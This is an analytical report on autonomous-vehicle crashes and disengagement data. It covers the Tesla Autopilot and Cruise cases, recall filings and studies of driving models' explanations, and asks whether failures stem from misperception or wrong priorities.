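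Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that end-to-end designs remove the interfaces that let engineers test each module separately. Engineers then often fix errors by changing the data and retraining, guided mainly by guesses. Motzkus and Bernhard tried to recover some of the lost structure with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They traced how these features affected the model's scores for possible paths, including scores for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Suppressing features linked to errors improved the driving without retraining.

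Suppose that suppressing one feature stops a model from running red lights. This shows that the feature affects the model's decisions, but not necessarily whether it represents a belief or a priority. The feature might have represented a mistaken belief that the light was green, or it might have given too much weight to making progress. To tell which, engineers would have to find out when the feature becomes active. If it is active mainly when glare makes a red light look green, it probably represents the mistaken belief.

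Waymo compromises by adding safety checks to an end-to-end model. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo, like Tesla, trains the model in its commercial cars end to end. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the model also outputs structured information, such as objects and road features, that the company can use for safety checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that purely end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". A separate system in Waymo's cars checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

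Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, criticized competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. Still, a list of objects gives investigators something to compare with what was on the road. It is weaker evidence than the Tempe logs because the parts of Waymo's model also exchange learned signals that people can't read directly. The list could correctly include a pedestrian while the planning part relied on a signal that barely registered one.

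Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both a path and a written explanation. An explanation such as "the pedestrian is waiting, so I will keep my speed" could help with the problem if it reflects the belief behind the path. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, found that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual information and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

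Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their written reasoning and measuring how much the path changed. Even the most effective edits to the meaning, in Alpamayo-1.5, moved the path only 19 percent as much as blanking out the cameras did. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had much more effect than changing its meaning.

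The researchers also checked whether the cars' paths matched the directions stated in their explanations. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of the 155 scenes where it had stated a move to the left or right. Bends in the road may account for some of the mismatch, because the researchers checked only which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, but AutoVLA was also one of the models whose path depended little on the text, so an explanation can match a car's behaviour without having caused it.

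*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which parts of a scene affect the car's behaviour. For example, the car may be moving because of a green light, while a parked car nearby makes no difference. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at predicting how the car's path should change if the scene were different. So a model can give the right reason for slowing down and still plan the wrong path.

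Investigators can still run a model again with altered input. Manalu and colleagues removed objects from the input that the models had cited as reasons for their actions. The new explanations no longer mentioned those objects, but the models' paths did not always match them. After a crash, an investigator could instead make a half-hidden pedestrian easier to see in the recorded images. If the model still drove on, the likely cause would be bad priorities or poor planning. If it braked, the result would be less informative, because even the impatient car in the earlier example would have slowed if it had been certain.

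## Failures of the people and companies around the car

Even when investigators know what a car's software estimated and how it ranked the outcomes, they often name a cause outside the software. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB cited the operator's inattention and Uber's safety culture. The board looks for changes that would prevent the next crash, and doesn't assign fault or legal liability. A driver, a manufacturer, a road agency or a regulator may have to make those changes. The safety engineer Philip Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the board typically addresses each recommendation to a particular party, so one crash can produce different recommendations for a carmaker, a fleet operator and a regulator.

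### Three Autopilot crashes

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. Neither the driver nor the car braked, although the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that Autopilot "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing the car's path. This limitation was more basic than trouble seeing the truck's white side against a bright sky, which early accounts blamed. NHTSA surveyed a dozen other manufacturers, and none said its automatic brakes could handle crossing traffic either.

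Autopilot's perception was no worse than it should have been in 2016, when even a well-built system with the same sensors couldn't reliably detect crossing traffic. The car would have braked if it had detected the truck, which suggests a competence failure, but the fault lay in using Autopilot on that road. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions. Drivers could still switch it on elsewhere, even though the software could identify the type of road.

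The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed to the crash because it let him stop paying attention for long periods and ignore Tesla's own guidance. NHTSA had already closed its investigation without finding a defect, partly because it found no incident in which the system failed to perform as designed. The agencies agreed about what the software did, but the NTSB criticized the design itself.

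On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the paved area between the highway and an exit ramp. It hit a barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the steering to Autopilot's "system limitations". It concludes that Huang didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on Autopilot, and it lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor. The software failed in competence, since the car would have stayed in its lane if it had identified the lane correctly.

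Huang might have survived if the barrier's crash cushion had been working. According to Insurance Journal (2019), a Toyota Prius had hit the same cushion 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph, and its driver escaped major injury. The highway patrol failed to report the damage, and the state transportation department had not repaired it. The NTSB found systemic delays in such repairs and sent the state a recommendation before finishing its investigation of Huang's crash.

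The third crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019, was close to a repeat of Williston. A truck slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop, and a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under its trailer at 69 mph, killing the car's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives almost the same probable cause as for Williston, but adds Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits. The NTSB had recommended both steps in 2017. In September 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had never responded to its recommendation, while the NTSB listed the status of the same recommendation as acceptable for other carmakers.

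### Why drivers stop watching

During the Williston trip, the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and it later found the same complacency in Uber's operator in Tempe.

Adding software can therefore make a car more dangerous even if the software is fairly good. Suppose a driver alone misses one serious hazard in 1,000 and the software misses one in 100. If the driver stayed just as alert, and their misses were independent of the software's, together they would miss only one in 100,000. But if the driver relaxes and catches only half of what the software misses, they will miss one in 200, five times as many as the driver alone.

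Drivers can rely too much on a system even when they know its faults. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, Huang's car had steered towards the same spot days before the crash, and he had corrected it. He told relatives that this had happened there several times. He may have overestimated his own attention and expected to catch it again, or he may have given the game too much priority.

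Tesla judged whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. The NTSB called this a poor measure because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. By 2017, Cadillac was using a camera to track the driver's head. A new United Nations regulation would require lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch off after a minute. The Williston car had allowed almost six minutes without hands on the wheel. Tesla shortened the time allowed in September 2016, but in 2017 drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

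### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A driverless car has no supervisor aboard, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do after something goes wrong. Cruise's decision made a serious crash worse. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed what the company told regulators.

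On the night of October 2, 2023, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over it and landed in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. It stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault.

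Exponent thinks a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian. By its calculations, the Cruise car could have avoided her only by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. It sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. But the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before she landed, in view of the Cruise car's cameras. The Cruise car's software had forecast paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either would cross the car's own path, but not whether they might hit each other. This was a competence failure, and a better forecast would have given the car time to slow down.

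Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also criticizes what the car did earlier. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take any other action necessary for that person's safety. If the car broke that law, it did so because of its priorities. NHTSA separately investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

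The car dragged the pedestrian after its software wrongly concluded that the collision was on the car's side. The software inferred the point of impact from its record of nearby objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was low on the ground and mostly hidden from the relevant lidars, with only her raised leg visible, bent out towards the next lane. A side collision triggered a pull-over instead of the emergency stop used for frontal collisions. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map made it look for another place to stop.

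Cruise's designers had separately decided that the car should pull over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car was meant to minimize danger and disruption after a collision, often by getting out of traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, but the software couldn't identify what it had hit, and it was programmed to treat any such object as a possible person. The car still moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, though remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet.

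If dragging a trapped person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for another half minute, the car should wait for remote staff whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds one in 100,000. The chance is surely far higher after the car hits an unidentified object that might be a person. The designers may have put too much weight on clearing the road. Koopman suspects they were reacting to criticism of earlier traffic jams caused by stranded Cruise cars. Or they may have believed that the software would almost never confuse a frontal collision with a side one.

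The dragging belongs in the mixed category. If the software had located the pedestrian correctly, the car would have stayed put under the existing rule. If the rule had been to wait for remote staff, the car would probably have stayed put despite the software's mistake, although remote staff can be wrong too, as the school bus case in Austin showed. Cruise recalled 950 systems and updated the software that classifies collisions. That software also chooses what the car does next, so the filing doesn't show which of the two functions Cruise changed.

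### What Cruise told the authorities

The conduct of Cruise's staff after the crash didn't injure the pedestrian, so it doesn't belong in a classification of the car's failures, but it did affect how quickly the authorities could respond to the danger. At 3:45 a.m. the next day, an engineer told colleagues that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and more than 100 employees had received this information before that day's meetings with regulators. Cruise planned to play a video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept NHTSA and the California DMV from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

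Cruise also left it out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that didn't mention the Nissan. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days later.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. The firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors (GM). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal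 Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order with NHTSA.

### The case against a single cause

Exponent wrote that it couldn't assign a single root cause to the Cruise crash, in which the car dragged someone down the street, because the interactions were too complex. It also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the parts apparently worked as their designers had specified.

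Researchers in systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies how organizations and their machines produce accidents, would expect this. Its best-known advocate, Nancy Leveson of MIT, argues that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended, and that investigators should examine managers and regulators as part of the system. On this view, looking for a root cause is misleading because people tend to fix that cause and stop there.

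Quinn Emanuel wrote, correctly, that the crash would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Koopman replies that blaming the driver doesn't help identify what Cruise should improve. The dragging would also not have happened if the pedestrian had waited for the signal, if the car had anticipated the first collision, or if Cruise had kept a safety supervisor on board. Which of these someone calls "the cause" depends largely on what they can change.

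This is a good argument against putting a whole crash into one category, but the substitution test doesn't require a single cause. The test identifies, for one decision-maker at a time, which repair would have changed the outcome, and designers still need to know that. Engineers who learn that their company has a poor safety culture still have to decide whether to work on the lidar's blind spots or the pull-over rule. Cruise needed to fix both, because a car with better detection alone would drive off the next time it misjudged a collision. At Williston, changing Autopilot's priorities would not have helped, because it had not identified a truck to avoid.

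The systems-safety researchers have a stronger point, which is that repairing one part of a system can change how the other parts behave. In the earlier example, the driver and the software together miss one hazard in 200. If engineers halved the software's misses, from one in 100 to one in 200, and the driver relaxed further and caught only 20 percent of them instead of 50, together they would miss one hazard in 250, only a fifth fewer than before. The substitution test would overestimate the benefit because it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so it is less reliable for driver assistance than for driverless cars.

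### When a company deploys too early

Companies have beliefs and priorities too, so the substitution test can apply to them. A failure can come from a company's values even when nothing is wrong with the car's values.

Before the Williston crash, Tesla could have believed that drivers would follow the manual. That defence is much weaker for Delray Beach, because by then the NTSB had told the company that drivers were using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had recommended a remedy. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said on Good Morning America that, in the Williston crash, Autopilot "gave far too much leeway to the driver". Tesla might still have thought that Autopilot made such roads safer overall. The NTSB noted in 2017 that nobody could determine how such systems affected safety without reliable figures for the miles driven with them. If Tesla knew the danger and kept Autopilot available on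 those roads because customers liked it, that was a failure of values.

Cruise's case is harder to judge. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety supervisors too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons, and that it had plenty of warning because its cars kept getting in the way of emergency crews. GM told investors that Cruise aimed to offer its service "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric". That statement doesn't show which goal Cruise would put first if the two conflicted.

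Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash, and its chief executive justified the decision by calling the crash an extremely rare event. He may have been right, but the company had not yet worked out how rare it was. Cruise finished its analysis three weeks later and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

If a company's cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them also leads to deaths. This is a serious argument against delay when the only alternative is to keep the cars off the road, but companies can often take a less drastic precaution. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable highways, and Cruise could have made its cars wait a few seconds for remote staff. Waymo refused to suspend service in Austin at school pickup times, but Koopman suggests it could still have put safety drivers in its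 cars or used online bus trackers to route around school buses.

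## What thousands of disengagement and crash reports show

Investigators have examined only a few automated-car crashes as closely as the ones in Tempe and San Francisco. To estimate how common each kind of failure is, researchers have turned to California's disengagement reports and the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA, which are less detailed but number in the thousands. The researchers who sorted these reports had no category for a wrong priority, and the totals depend heavily on which companies filed reports and how they worded them. These limits weaken the apparent finding that cars misread the road far more often than they prioritize the wrong thing.

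### Why test drivers took over

Khan and colleagues sorted by cause the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported in California for 2022 and 2023. Excluding the few with no known cause, they attributed 24 percent to prediction, 21 percent to planning, 17 percent to perception, 17 percent to general system faults, 11 percent to control and 9 percent to localization. About 1 percent had causes outside the car, such as another driver's illegal manoeuvre. If these figures are taken at face value, at least 78 percent of the disengagements were competence failures, since planning is the only category in which a wrong priority could obviously be the cause.

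Between 2022 and 2023, though, the share for perception fell from 21 to 12 percent and for planning from 30 to 9 percent, while prediction rose from 19 to 30 percent and system faults from 11 to 24 percent. Some of this may reflect better software, but the mix of companies filing reports also changed. Apple, which was then testing self-driving cars, filed 73 percent of the reports in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023.

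Apple accounts for nearly all of the prediction failures. Khan and colleagues attributed 25 percent of Apple's 5,982 reports to prediction in 2022, and 60 percent of its 3,194 reports in 2023. Apple therefore filed about 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports from all companies. Prediction is the most common cause overall, but without Apple it would account for roughly 2 percent of reports.

The share of Apple's reports that blamed planning fell from 32 to 8 percent over the same period. Its planners may have improved, or its test drivers may have started choosing different words. Drivers wrote their descriptions using prompts from their own company, and Khan and colleagues noticed that some prompts changed between the two years. Other companies' reports seem to reflect their own wording habits just as much. Motional attributed at least 90 percent of its disengagements to system faults in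 both years, while Waymo attributed about half of its own to control. Companies also decided which takeovers to report. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where nothing bad would have followed.

The totals also depend on how often reports repeat the same wording. Only 4 percent of the reports had distinct descriptions, so one stock phrase could add hundreds of cases to a category. If each distinct description counts once, control, at 28 percent, replaces prediction as the leading cause in 2023. That result also depends heavily on Bosch, a newcomer that supplied 45 percent of the distinct descriptions that year and mostly cited control problems.

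Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the 2023 reports differently, using software to group the descriptions by vocabulary. More than half of the reports, 3,566 of 6,584, fell into a group that Ward labelled "Safety Protocol Deviations". Of these, 1,926 described a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Wrong predictions are competence failures, although the group's label suggests value failures. Khan and colleagues' figures imply a very close number of prediction failures for Apple, so these are probably mostly the same reports.

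Findings for earlier years differ just as much. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, as summarized by Khan and colleagues, analyzed reports from 2014 to 2018. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements in that period, but the analysis covers only 5,731, mainly because two companies had given the same description for every human takeover. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, 2021) trained a language model to extract causes and tabulated 9,511 cases from 2014 to 2020. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, 2025) classified about 39,000 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022.

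| Analysis | Period | Perception | Planning | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 21% | 35% | Hardware and software, 26% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2014–2020 | 14% | 23% | Control, 25% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2019–2022 | 10% | 17% | Operator takeover, 39% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022 | 21% | 30% | Prediction, 19% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2023 | 12% | 9% | Prediction, 30% |

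Planning's share ranges from 9 to 35 percent, and perception's from 10 to 21. The studies also use different categories. Only Khan and colleagues have a separate one for prediction, so the other studies must have counted wrong forecasts under something else. "Operator takeover", the largest category in Kohanpour and colleagues' study, shows who ended the automated driving but not why.

No comparable breakdown of causes appears to exist for 2024 or 2025, and the companies and mileage behind the reports have kept changing. Test mileage fell by more than half, to about 4.5 million, in the year to November 2024, according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025). It doubled the following year. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog points out that Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement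 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such records can be accurate without measuring what people want to know. A disengagement rate reflects a company's choice of routes and its reporting habits as well as its software. The paper's argument is about ranking companies by safety, but it applies equally to ranking causes of failure.

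### Most takeovers prevent no crash

Disengagements are also a poor measure of harm. Test drivers initiated 86 percent of them in 2022 and 2023, and companies had told the drivers to take over if they had any doubt. Before California replaced disengagement reporting, companies and other interested parties asked for a measure that would avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety-related deactivations", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

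Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, studied the link between takeovers and crashes. They cite earlier research that found one crash for every 178 disengagements between 2014 and 2017. Their own study covers 168 crashes in California from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or shortly before it. In 41 of these, someone or something had switched off the automated system before the impact. Song and colleagues matched the crashes to the companies' disengagement reports to find out why:

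- In 19 cases, the operator took over as a precaution.
- In 16, the takeover was a reaction to a reckless road user nearby.
- In three, the car had made an unwanted movement.
- Two were planned tests, and one was the operator's mistake.

None of the 41 came from a perception, hardware or software problem, although such problems dominate the disengagement reports as a whole. The faults that most often make a test driver take over may therefore be quite different from those that lead to crashes. One likely reason is that a driver who notices a fault in time usually prevents the crash.

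The companies' descriptions also limit what we can conclude from this result. We can't tell from "precaution" what the operator was worried about, and the three unwanted movements could have come from bad control, a wrong forecast or a planner with poor priorities. If a car edged towards a cyclist because it gave too little weight to the cyclist's safety, the company could honestly have reported either a precaution or an unwanted movement.

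### A language model sorts the crash reports

Crash reports avoid one of these problems because they cover collisions instead of near misses and disengagements by nervous drivers. *CRASH* (Silva, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to classify 2,168 reports from NHTSA's database for 2021 to 2025 by whether the automated system had contributed, the primary cause, and which part of the system had failed.

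The model classified 69 percent of the incidents as caused by the system, 27 percent by people and 3 percent by the environment. Of the 1,497 system failures, it classified 1,245 as failures of perception, 149 of planning, 49 of control and 32 of the handover between software and driver. If these figures were right, perception failures would outnumber planning failures by more than eight to one, which would be strong evidence that misperception is the main problem.

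The researchers' own checks give little reason to trust that ratio. Five members of their group reviewed 50 cases, with two reviewers per case, and counted the model's answer as correct if either reviewer accepted it. By this lenient standard, the model was right about whether the system had contributed in 86 percent of cases and about the primary cause in 76 percent, but it named the right subsystem in only 46 percent. The reviewers agreed with each other 53 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the question. In up to 68 percent of cases, they found too little information to identify the failed subsystem.

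Another test by Silva and colleagues suggests that the model overestimated the role of perception. They compared the model with a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the full dataset. For the failed subsystem, that answer must have been perception, which the model had chosen in 57 percent of all reports. The baseline scored 22 percent, so the reviewers' answers supported perception in only about 11 of the 50 cases. Many of the other reports were probably too vague to support any answer.

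The instructions may have pushed the model in this direction. Only one of the two worked examples included a system failure, in which a car failed to detect a pedestrian, and it was labelled a perception failure. The instructions also required the model to count any delayed detection or reaction as a failure of the automated vehicle.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made a different kind of mistake with the same sort of reports. It had to decide from the companies' narratives whether the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang checked its answers against the reports' separate records of where each vehicle was damaged. The damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognized only seven of them. Although Jang had told it to ignore fault and consider only the geometry of the impact, its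 answers still tended to follow the company's version of events.

Narratives also leave out facts that the company entered elsewhere on the form. In 18 percent of crashes in which an air bag went off, the narrative never mentioned the air bag, and Jang's model classified the crash from the narrative as too minor to report to the police. Silva and colleagues also gave their model the rest of the form, so it could find facts missing from the narrative. But companies often leave what the software detected or forecast off the form entirely, so the model could not recover those details.

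### Who hit whom

The claim that the system caused 69 percent of crashes is also hard to reconcile with the findings of Song and colleagues. In 92 percent of the crashes they studied, another road user ran into the automated car. In 40 percent, the automated car had stopped first.

Jang found a similar pattern in newer data from across the country. The study compares driverless cars with human drivers in rear-end crashes that caused an injury, set off an air bag or led to a tow. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1 for human drivers as a group. Driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.121 with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.23.

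Driverless cars were also more often stationary in other kinds of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, they were stationary at impact 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Crashes with no other vehicle involved and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

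An automated car can still help cause a crash in which another vehicle hits it, for instance by braking needlessly because it misperceived something or because its braking threshold is too low. Song and colleagues found that about a fifth of the crashes they studied happened right after the automated car began to move, and another fifth right after it began to slow. They suggest that the car may have surprised other drivers.

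Needless braking doesn't seem to be a large problem for Waymo, however. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. If they often braked without reason, they should have been hit from behind more often than human drivers.

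These results make it unlikely that perception failures caused most of the crashes in Silva and colleagues' dataset. About half of the incidents were rear-end collisions, and better detection of the road ahead rarely keeps a car from being hit from behind. Silva and colleagues say that slow perception or decisions plausibly contributed to 583 of the rear-end crashes, but that judgement comes from the same model.

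Silva and colleagues' dataset includes 352 reports about Level 2 driver-assistance systems. They removed more than 2,200 others, mostly because the narrative was missing or the company had kept it confidential. Level 2 cars complicate the comparison because they more often hit the other vehicle. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) identified a large group of highway crashes in which front damage to a Tesla coincided with rear damage to another vehicle. Part of the difference may come from how manufacturers learn about crashes. They often rely on data the car transmits, and a hard frontal impact is more likely to trigger a transmission than a gentle bump from behind.

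Most crashes in the driverless data are also minor. IIHS estimated in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that people would probably have reported only 22 percent of 736 crashes to the police. That leaves about 160 crashes of any consequence, and the automated car was not the main contributor to most of them. Thousands of crash reports therefore contain only a small number of cases in which the software's beliefs or priorities could have made the difference.

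### Where wrong priorities go in the data

Even in those cases, the reports would rarely identify a wrong priority. Silva and colleagues' model could assign failures to perception, planning, control, software, hardware or handover. If a car correctly identified a cyclist but passed too close to save time, the model could classify this as a planning failure, the same category as a planner that crashed or ran out of time. The model could also miss the wrong priority altogether. It flagged a late response in 57 percent of all reports, but a car with a high braking threshold also responds late, even if it detected the obstacle immediately.

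Two categories in the disengagement studies come closer to suggesting wrong values. One is "failure to yield/give priority to another road user," which Khan and colleagues list under planning. A car that fails to yield may have put its own progress first, but it may also have missed the other vehicle or expected it to slow down. This category made up 12 percent of reports in 2022 and 1 percent in 2023. More than half of the 2022 cases must have come from Apple, because all the other companies together had only about 430 planning failures of any kind.

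The other is "traffic rule", which accounted for 6 percent of the failures in an analysis of 2021 reports that Khan and colleagues summarize. It covers both violations of rules such as right of way and failures to recognize a sign or traffic light. It would therefore include a car that didn't detect a stop sign and a car that detected it and drove on. The same analysis attributed 50 percent of failures to the software's picture of its surroundings and 43 percent to its motion plans.

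Many planning failures have nothing to do with priorities. Zhang and colleagues quote a 2015 Volkswagen report that gives the cause as "Planner not ready" and a 2019 Apple report that reads "Motion planning timed out". Such failures to find any action help explain why planning made up 44 percent of the disengagements that the software itself started. Software can detect that it has no plan, but when a plan follows bad priorities, a human usually has to intervene because the software judges the plan by those same priorities.

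When a human does object, the report may not include the reason. Zhang and colleagues quote an Uber report dated March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the Tempe crash, that reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". Khan and colleagues classify problems with speed, braking and acceleration as control problems, so wrong priorities can also end up in that category. If a test driver brakes because the car is going too fast past a row of parked cars, "speed control" is a natural description whether the car misjudged the danger or gave too much weight to saving time.

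The share of disengagements caused by wrong values could therefore be lower or higher than the 21 percent attributed to planning. If one in ten planning disengagements and none of the others came from wrong priorities, value failures would make up about 2 percent of the total. If half of the planning disengagements and one in ten of the others did, the figure would be about 18 percent. The reports contain no evidence that favors either assumption.

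The clearest value failures found by other means would barely appear in either dataset. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so Waymo didn't have to file crash reports. It didn't have to file disengagement reports either, because the incidents happened in commercial service outside California. Tesla's rolling stops came from a driver-assistance system and caused no known crash. Cruise did file a crash report about its car that dragged a pedestrian, but left out the dragging. Anyone classifying that report by its narrative would probably have blamed the driver of the Nissan.

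### How human drivers compare

Researchers have been more willing to look for bad choices when a person was driving. In a study for IIHS, *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from a national survey. They sorted the ways drivers contributed to the crashes into five categories: perceiving, predicting, planning and deciding, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacity, such as being drunk or asleep. A crash could fall into several categories.

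Perception errors alone explained 23 percent of the crashes, and driver incapacity another 10 percent. The researchers assumed that automated cars would avoid all of these, because they would have better sensors and never drink or doze off, which leaves two-thirds of the crashes. Errors in planning and deciding played a part in 41 percent, errors in carrying out a manoeuvre in 23 percent, and errors in prediction in 17 percent. The bad decisions commonly included speeding and illegal manoeuvres.

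IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) concluded that avoiding the other two-thirds would require cars that put safety ahead of speed and convenience. That conclusion is too strong, because the two-thirds include crashes in which drivers misjudged a gap or steered badly in an emergency. Better priorities would not have fixed those errors directly, although a slower car would have left more room for error. The 41 percent is a better guide to how often choices matter, though even some of those drivers may have underestimated the danger rather than accepted it.

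The breakdown of causes in human crashes also depends on how the crashes are sorted. In the 1990s crash reports described by Khan and colleagues, recognition errors were almost twice as common as decision errors, nearly the reverse of the IIHS result. The older analysis assigned each crash one primary cause. Mueller and colleagues allowed several causes per crash, and their 23 percent for perception includes only crashes with no other kind of error.

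The comparison still suggests that a wrong priority is a common cause of crashes when people drive, and that automated cars could inherit the problem. A company that trains its software on human driving, or adjusts it to please impatient riders, may reproduce some of the same choices. Mueller and colleagues warn that designers will have to put safety ahead of what occupants want when the two conflict. In the IIHS study, Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers, which suggests that its cars have avoided much of this problem so far. But the lower rate could also be due to better sensors and constant attention, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

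Mueller and colleagues used nearly the same steps as Khan and colleagues, from perceiving to carrying out a manoeuvre, but they had full case files and could record speeding and illegal manoeuvres separately within the planning step. Regulators could get similar detail about automated cars by asking companies to report whether the software had identified the hazard before the takeover or crash, and what probability of collision it had estimated. This would distinguish a car that identified the hazard, estimated the risk correctly and went ahead anyway from one that never detected the hazard.

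## An estimate of the split from recalls and investigations

Recall filings and completed NTSB investigations are much rarer than crash reports, but they more often include an account of what the software got wrong. Classifying each one gives a rough estimate of how often the failure came from wrong priorities. This estimate uses 20 cases: 19 recalls of automated driving software that five companies filed between March 2022 and November 2026, and the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash. It may be missing a recall by a small developer. It also leaves out the NTSB's investigation of a 2017 collision in Las Vegas, in which a truck reversed into a stopped driverless shuttle, but adding that case would barely change the totals.

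### The coding rule

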